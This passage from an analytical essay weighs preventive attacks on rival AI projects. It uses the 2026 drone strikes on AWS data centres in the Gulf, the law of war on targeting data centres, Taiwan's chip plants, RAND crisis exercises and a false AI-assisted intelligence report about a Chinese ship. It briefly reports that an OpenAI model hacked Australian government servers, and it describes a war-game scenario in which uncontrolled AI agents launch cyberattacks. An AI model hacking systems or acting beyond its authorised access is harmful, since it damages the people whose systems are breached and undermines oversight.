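The bombing also prevented an inspection of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says that the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

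Iran's response is a problem for MAIM, which needs rival projects to stay visible. A government whose AI project had just been sabotaged would have good reason to move what was left and stop talking to inspectors. The attacker would delay its rival by some months but then know less about its rival's progress. It also could not count on the victim giving in. In July 2026 American intelligence analysts judged that continuing strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026).

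### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The 2026 war also brought the first known air strikes on commercial data centres. Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning.

Sources differ on whether Iran aimed at the Bahrain site. According to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), AWS said that drones had "directly struck" the two sites in the Emirates, but that a strike nearby had damaged the one in Bahrain. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage to falling debris. Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site deliberately. Fars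 had an interest in presenting a near miss as a success, and AWS is best placed to know how its building was damaged. But AWS cannot know where the drone was meant to land, so the question remains open.

The strikes caused fires and cut off power, and water from the firefighting did further damage. AWS divides each region into separate "availability zones" so that customers' services can keep running if one fails. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) describes how two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain failed together. People lost access to banking, payment and food-delivery apps, and businesses lost some of the software they relied on.

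AWS became less optimistic about repairs over time. In early March it expected a "prolonged" recovery. Another Bahrain zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline, and at the end of that month AWS said recovery would take several months. On 15 September it said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It was still working on the other two Emirati zones and promised its Bahraini customers another update in early 2027. Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

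Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the attacks. Iranian state media said the purpose was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. This explanation seems doubtful, because blowing up a building would not obviously reveal what it was used for. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli armed forces used the sites, and suggests that Iran wanted to do damage, disrupt daily life and send a message. The drones damaged the buildings and also the Gulf's reputation for safety, which had helped draw technology companies to the region, as had its cheap energy.

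News reports also described a strike on a data centre in Tehran during the same war. Much less is known about it than about the Gulf strikes, so it supports few conclusions. But RUSI says that American and Israeli attacks on Iran's civilian infrastructure included physical and cyber attacks on digital systems.

None of these attacks was meant to stop a country from developing AI. Iran was already at war, and the Gulf sites were running services for banks and shops. The strikes show how badly a few drones can damage a data centre and how long repairs take. They also show that a government with little left to lose will attack a data centre. They are very weak evidence of whether a government at peace would start a war to stop a training run.

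### When a data centre is a lawful target

Under the law of war, every object is either civilian or a military objective, and armed forces may attack only military objectives. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data centre is a military objective only if its current or intended use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

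A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon does not meet these conditions, because the particular building has to serve the armed forces. A data centre that processes intelligence or runs a targeting model would qualify, but not one that trained such a model last year and now serves only civilians. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian. If Iranian state media accurately described the attack's purpose as finding out what a data centre does, the attack would therefore have broken the rules.

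Many data centres have both military and civilian users. Once the military use meets both conditions, most lawyers regard the entire building as a military objective, as one told The Intercept (2026). The attacker must still ask whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about what to count:

- The United States and Israel do not count the civilian parts of an object that an attacker cannot divide. Destroying a bank's servers in the same building as a military system would not weigh against the attack, but killing people in or near the building would.
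- The International Committee of the Red Cross does count them. The attacker would also have to consider a more precise method that spared the civilian servers.

Both sides count foreseeable physical harm further away, such as deaths in a hospital that loses its computer systems. Mere inconvenience, such as customers being unable to see their bank balance, does not count.

SMEX, a digital rights organization in Lebanon, thinks data centres should not be lawful targets. Few armed forces are likely to accept this while they run their own systems in commercial data centres. Separating military from civilian computing would be more practical. South Korea has a separate data centre for defence documents, and the American armed forces can use self-contained modules that Amazon makes for them. The American government generally requires contractors to store its data in the United States or on its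 own military sites, so the Gulf sites probably did not hold secret American files.

The law would be hard to apply to an attack on an AI project. A commercial laboratory's next model may have obvious military uses, but the law requires a real contribution to military action and an expected advantage that is not speculative. A rival would have trouble showing either while the model was still in training, though less trouble if the laboratory's government had already taken control of the project. Backups would also weaken the legal case for an attack, because destroying one of several copies brings little military advantage to weigh against the harm to civilians.

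These rules apply once a war has begun. A state that bombed a data centre in peacetime would also have to justify using force at all, which would reopen the disagreement between Webster and Root about how imminent a threat must be.

### What survives an attack

Egypt lost most of its air force in one morning in 1967 because the aircraft stood on a small number of airfields. AI computing is spread over many more sites, and its owners hold most of their wealth elsewhere. Amazon's damaged sites were part of a wider Middle Eastern investment of 5.3 billion dollars, according to Leeds Beckett University (2026). *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to spend 220 billion dollars on infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026. At that rate, it would spend 5.3 billion dollars in about nine days.

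A frontier training run is harder to move than a banking app because it needs many thousands of chips with fast connections between them. But developers save copies of a model as they train it, so after an attack, those with another cluster could continue from the last copy.

Model weights are also far easier to protect than uranium. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single drive. To destroy the model, an attacker would have to find every copy, which would be impossible for an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro because copies exist all over the world. But this protection depends on keeping copies in more than one place. AWS customers who kept their data only in Bahrain lost it for good in the Gulf strikes.

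Staff usually survive as well, and they remember what they learned. After Osirak, Iraq rebuilt its programme around Jafar and his colleagues. Israel has tried to prevent this in Iran by killing nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, told Slattery and colleagues that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". By know-how he meant the practical skill that makes a bomb work as intended. AI laboratories are partly protected against such losses, because much of their method is code that they can copy along with the weights.

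A government can order a defeated army to regroup, but Amazon, as a private company, decides for itself whether rebuilding in Bahrain makes commercial sense. A company may also seek compensation. Leeds Beckett University discusses whether Amazon could claim it under the treaties that protect foreign investors, about 2,660 of which are in force.

A data centre abroad brings its host country into the conflict. Just Security concludes that Iran's strikes on the Gulf states began an armed conflict with the Emirates and Bahrain, in addition to its war with the United States and Israel. RUSI asks whether governments should require physical protection for foreign-owned data centres on their soil, and what the owners should do in return. By September the Emirates were considering underground data centres, according to the Tom's Hardware article *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

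American companies still plan to build in the region. Kahn writes that the Stargate campus planned for Abu Dhabi would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. A rival that wanted to slow American AI might see a site there as a safer and more tempting target than one in Texas, because no American city would be nearby and fewer Americans would die. But the rival would be gambling on how the US government regards American property in an allied country.

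### What is slow to replace

Buildings, chips and power equipment are much harder to replace than weights. Six months after the drones hit, AWS was still replacing damaged infrastructure in the Emirates, even though few companies have more money or more experience building data centres. Buyers of the largest electrical transformers often wait two years or more. The best chips are also scarce, so a company that lost 100,000 of them could not replace them quickly.

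Rapid growth makes up for much of this. Suppose a country's capacity was doubling every nine months before an attack destroyed a fraction *s* of it. If new chips keep arriving at the rate they would have without the attack, the country gets back to its old level after 9 × log₂(1 + *s*) months.

| Share of capacity destroyed | Time to regain the old level |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 days |
| 20% | 2.4 months |
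| 50% | 5.3 months |
| 100% | 9 months |

Delaney counted a Chinese campaign as successful if it caused a six-month delay. By this calculation, China would have to destroy about 59 per cent of American capacity to do that. Such a campaign would be far larger than the drone strikes, which damaged three buildings, and would look like a general war.

The calculation is optimistic in assuming that companies have powered buildings ready for the new chips. If they don't, they would have to wait for transformers and construction, and recovery could take years. The percentages might also understate the harm from an attack on the few sites large enough for a frontier training run. But the owners could shorten the delay by moving chips from paying customers to research, though they would lose some revenue.

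An attack on data centres alone would probably set a large country back by months, unless it was so big that anyone would consider it an act of war. To delay the country by years, an attacker would have to stop the supply of new chips.

### Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those that Nvidia and Google design for AI. Most of its leading plants are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. These plants are very hard to replace. TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in 2020 and did not begin volume production there until late 2024, even with American government support and no enemy interfering.

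If Taiwan's output stopped, existing data centres would keep running, but American companies would lose most of their growth in capacity. If they could find almost no other supply, their capacity would be half the expected level after nine months and a quarter of it after eighteen. China would suffer too, since its electronics industry buys many Taiwanese chips. But American export controls already keep many of the best AI chips from Chinese companies, so the loss would probably slow American AI more, the kind of trade Mueller compares to exchanging a rook for a queen.

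China could not make that exchange as quietly as a state might corrupt a training run. Bombing the plants would be an attack on Taiwan, and the United States might defend it. Capturing the plants would not be enough, because they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers that would stop arriving. A blockade would cut off the chips without destroying anything, but China would have to keep ships around the island for weeks and be ready to fight anyone who tried to break through.

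At this point the comparison with 1914, 1967 and 1973 becomes much stronger. To invade across about a hundred miles of sea, China would have to gather a large fleet and tens of thousands of troops at ports, where satellites would detect them. Taiwan would have to decide when to call up its reservists. Doing so early would disrupt its economy and might appear to provoke China, but waiting might repeat Israel's mistake of 1973. The United States would send ships and aircraft towards the region, which China could interpret as protection for Taiwan or as preparation for an attack.

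A first strike could also win a battle here. Many American aircraft in the western Pacific would operate from a few large bases in Japan and Guam, within range of Chinese missiles. China's invasion ships would be exposed while loading. Each side could therefore destroy forces that were about to be used against it. Hardened shelters and more airfields would reduce the advantage of striking first, as Egypt's shelters had by 1973.

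A dispute over AI could lead to such a crisis without either government planning it. China might blockade Taiwan because it feared that American companies were about to begin an intelligence recursion. The United States might see the blockade as the start of an invasion and move its forces. Sabotage would then be especially dangerous. If a large American data centre failed that week, officials in Washington would have to decide whether China wanted to slow a training run or to blind American forces before an attack. With a fleet loading in Chinese ports, they might have only a few days to investigate, instead of the weeks they could take in an ordinary month.

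Weather and logistics would also limit when China could invade Taiwan, whereas AI development has no such timetable. A large sea crossing is much easier in some months, usually in spring and autumn, when there are fewer storms and the water is calmer, and an invasion force cannot stay loaded for long. A Chinese leader who had gathered one would have to use it or send it home, and American and Taiwanese commanders would know about the same time limits.

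## Crisis exercises and recent US–China episodes

As far as is publicly known, no state has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival's AI project. The nearest thing to evidence about how leaders would behave comes from crisis exercises, in which officials and specialists play leaders in an invented emergency. RAND has run hundreds of these for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

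### The "Day After AGI" exercises

In the exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), ten to 16 people meet for two hours and need no preparation. RAND chooses them for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge. Some groups play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis, with a facilitator as the National Security Advisor. Other groups speak as themselves. An expert briefs the players on a crisis, they discuss it, and they receive further news in a second turn. Finally, they recommend a course of action to the president.

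The scenario closest to a mobilization crisis is Two Moonshots, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in another report, *Infinite Potential*. RAND ran it six times. In the first turn, players read American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asked for direct government support because it had passed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI.

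The players had to judge how much of this to believe. China's schedule made sense only if AGI was technically within reach, and the American company had an obvious interest in exaggerating. Players wanted the government to be able to check such claims and quickly assess whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Many recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some identified ways to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Their other advice depended on what worried them.

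| What players believed or emphasized | What they favoured |
|---|---|
| AGI gives a first-mover advantage | A more aggressive response that bypasses normal government procedures |
| Falling behind China matters more than threats to humanity | Countering China's progress or speeding up America's |
| Safety risks matter most | Giving up some advantage to reach an understanding with China |

"First-mover advantage" here means the benefit of reaching AGI first, not of attacking first. According to Predd and colleagues, players' views of this advantage still affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

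The finding fits Mueller's argument that beliefs about AGI can cause a war whether or not they are true. Frelinger and Mueller likewise trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage. But the exercises don't prove that the belief made players aggressive. RAND did not assign beliefs to the players, and a player who already distrusted China might both expect a decisive advantage and want a strong response.

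The readiness to bypass procedure is the most worrying part. Consulting other agencies takes time, but it gives someone a chance to notice that an intelligence report is wrong or that a plan has a dangerous consequence. A president who cuts people out of a decision to save a few days could end up as badly informed as Bethmann Hollweg was about the plan to seize Liège.

Two Moonshots also gives players a clearer signal than real AI development has so far. They learn of a government decision, a budget and a deadline all at once, which is much more like Russia's mobilization order than like a company building data centres. The budget alone would be a weak signal. Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 was larger than the budget of the whole fictional Chinese programme, and nobody treated it as the start of a countdown.

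Smith and colleagues report on four runs of a different scenario, Robot Insurgency, which bears on sabotage. Players faced a huge cyberattack that the American government could not trace. Those who blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI wanted very different responses, some of them incompatible. About a week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

These runs suggest a problem with Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that anonymous sabotage can still deter. A government that cannot identify the saboteur still has to respond, and it may retaliate against the wrong country or mistake an accident for an attack.

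### What the players did not face

Writing for RAND, Girven describes the goal of the exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". That is sensible, because players in a two-hour exercise risk nothing by recommending a confrontation with China, while a president who did so might lose several cities. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. Players may gamble more freely than real leaders, or they may stay calmer than officials who are frightened and haven't slept.

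Six runs is also a small sample. If five of the six groups had recommended the same course, the share of all such groups that would recommend it could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to more than 99 per cent, even if RAND had picked its players at random.

The designers also decide what the threshold is and when someone crosses it. Players can question the American company's claim to have built AGI, but they know something important has happened because RAND has convened them to discuss it. In a real race, officials might argue for months about whether there was a crisis at all. An exercise that starts with a crisis can't show whether a government would recognize an intelligence recursion in time, or would believe in one that wasn't happening.

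Results can also vary between games that look alike. An article in War on the Rocks describes games in which AI models played two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. Earlier studies had led the designers to expect escalation, but the two states avoided war. The designers then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states avoided war again. AI players are a poor substitute for presidents, but if results can vary this much between similar games, one set of games with human players shouldn't be treated as conclusive either.

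*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes crisis games from 2023 that were closer to a controlled experiment. CSIS randomly varied the rival's level of AI and found no observable effect on the players' strategy. This is evidence against the idea that any improvement in a rival's AI will frighten leaders into acting. But such games rarely have enough players to rule out a modest effect, and a rival with better military software is less alarming than one that may soon dominate everyone.

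The RAND and CSIS results are compatible if leaders react mainly to the belief that a lead would be decisive. A better test would be to give every team the same scenario but tell half of them that the advantage from AGI would last and the other half that it would soon fade. If both groups gave the same advice, Mueller's argument about beliefs would look much weaker.

The largest gap is that China only follows a script when every player is advising the American president, so it can't become frightened of them and change its plans. This format therefore can't produce Arnold's preemptive spiral, in which each government reacts to the other's fear.

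Some war games have a Chinese team, but Americans often play it. The article *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a game that Stanford University's Hoover Institution held in Washington. Its author played a senior Chinese general alongside congressional-style staffers and China specialists from both American parties, and the fictional crisis over Taiwan came to the brink of all-out war. A game like this is good evidence of how specialists in Washington expect Chinese leaders to act, but if they misunderstand those leaders, the game will be wrong in the same way.

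### The false report about a Chinese ship

A real scare in 2026 involved both AI and a possible clash with China. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September.

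The report was false. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced it with a large language model, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation.

Repetition by many outlets does not make the story better established. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources. The accounts also leave some doubt about what the AI did. Biddle writes that the analyst used it to generate the report. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) describes an analyst using a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, while The Straits Times attributes the misidentification to the analyst. A more reliable model might have prevented the scare if the chatbot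 invented the nuclear components. But if the analyst misread the cargo and the chatbot turned the mistake into a convincing report, a better model might have made things worse.

Biddle's title overstates how close the two countries came to war. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, China accepted an inspection in a Saudi port. The inspectors did not find the chemicals and the United States refused to apologize, which caused lasting anger in China but no fighting. The 2026 plan was riskier, because American troops were preparing to board the ship by force during a war, and China's navy is far stronger than it was in 1993. Shots between the two navies were a real possibility, but a war would still have required several more bad decisions.

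The supposed danger was nuclear, and AI was used to handle intelligence. Fear of China's AI development played no part in the scare, so the episode is not evidence that a state will attack because its rival is about to build superintelligence. The episode does resemble 1914 as evidence that a government may act on bad information because it thinks it is running out of time. American forces could stop the ship only until it reached port, so waiting for better intelligence might have meant losing the chance.

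### AI in warning and command

AI can also reduce the time for decisions by speeding up military operations. Military Times cites a Washington Post report that software produced hundreds of target coordinates on the opening day of the war with Iran. This helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Sources told CNN that US Central Command had created coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show a school. A central question in the inquiries that followed was whether a person had verified the target.

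Targets can still be checked at this speed. If each check takes ten minutes, 1,000 targets need about 167 hours of work, which seven people on duty around the clock could finish in a day. A large military can easily provide that staff, but its commanders must decide before the war that the checks are worth it, and must stop a strike when a checker raises a doubt.

A rule that humans must make the final decision does not solve this problem. The United States and China have both said that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* welcomes this nonbinding consensus but warns that AI could still give leaders false confidence in their information. The risk extends to ordinary sensors and intelligence systems that are not usually considered part of the nuclear force. In the case of the ship,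 people made the decisions and were still preparing to act on a false report.

Governments in 1914 usually took a day or two to respond to signs of a rival's mobilization. AI could cut that to minutes by drafting the warning and listing the targets at once. This could happen in a crisis over Taiwan or Iran even if neither side cared who reached AGI first. If leaders also believed that AGI was at stake, they might be tempted to skip the checks, as some players in Two Moonshots were willing to bypass normal procedures. Officials caught the mistake about the Chinese ship because they still had time.

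### The talks between Trump and Xi

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. They told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. CNAS thought this improved the prospects for AI diplomacy.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington in September. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), the columnist Cory Alpert called it an opportunity to put meaningful guard rails on AI. On the second day of the visit, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers, which made the need for guard rails harder to ignore. Alpert's column appeared on 30 September, six days after the state dinner, and still called for them, which suggests that the visit had not produced any that Alpert thought adequate. But one opinion column is weak evidence, since diplomats can agree to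 continue work without announcing it.

In November, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Players in Two Moonshots who worried most about safety came to a similar view, but those who worried most about China did not. An argument from rational self-interest will therefore persuade only leaders who accept its assumptions about what they stand to gain or lose.

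A channel for talks is less ambitious than a treaty, but it could help in a crisis. In July 1914, governments began to look for a settlement only when little time was left. If American and Chinese officials had already discussed which AI projects alarmed them, they would at least know what to ask for.

Talks about frontier AI might not have helped with the ship, though, because that required fast contact between the two armed forces. American officers would also have had to decide whether to ask China about the cargo. Asking might have cleared up the mistake, but it would also have warned the crew.

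### How the two governments see the race

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that more than 1,300 AI workers had called for the United States to slow development. Some in the Trump administration responded, "What about China?" They believed the United States was about six months ahead and feared losing that lead. Their disagreement with the AI workers looks much like the one among RAND's players, so the exercises seem realistic on this point.

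A country that fears losing its lead has a preventive motive, as Burdette and Demelash warned about an AGI monopoly. But The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an argument in Washington over export controls on Nvidia's best chips, not attacks on data centres. Supporters hope the controls will keep China from catching up. Others worry that Chinese companies will buy the chips on the black market or put more effort into making their own.

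China's official position is more cooperative. Its 2025 global action plan for AI called for international cooperation on both development and regulation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organization, distrusts the offer. It argues that China has a history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to stop other countries from enforcing the obligations, and that rules proposed by China would mostly hurt the United States.

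That history is a reason to insist on verification, but it does not show that the Chinese government is insincere about avoiding a disaster. A government can want rules that favour it and also want to prevent a war. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) quotes a researcher who described the Chinese as very concerned to keep military AI under control. But an official plan and an outsider's impression are weak evidence of what Xi and his advisers privately believe.

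China's economic choices may reveal more, because they cost money. According to a JPMorganChase report, the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring an unassailable strategic advantage, while China is betting that using AI widely, at large scale and in physical systems, will matter more. China is still competing at the frontier, with its best models only months behind, but it does not appear to have staked everything on crossing a single threshold first.

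In Two Moonshots, by contrast, fictional Chinese leaders commit $200 billion to reaching AGI within a year. This plan is much closer to JPMorganChase's description of the American bet than to its description of the Chinese one. The scenario is reasonable for contingency planning, because officials should prepare for dangers they don't expect, but it is a poor guide to current Chinese policy. If Chinese leaders think adoption matters most, they have less reason to attack an American laboratory that is about to finish a better model.

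They could change their minds quickly. If an American company announced that it had reached AGI, as the one in Two Moonshots did, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it. American officials could ask to see the model, but Chinese officials would have to rely on spies, public statements and whatever Washington chose to tell them.
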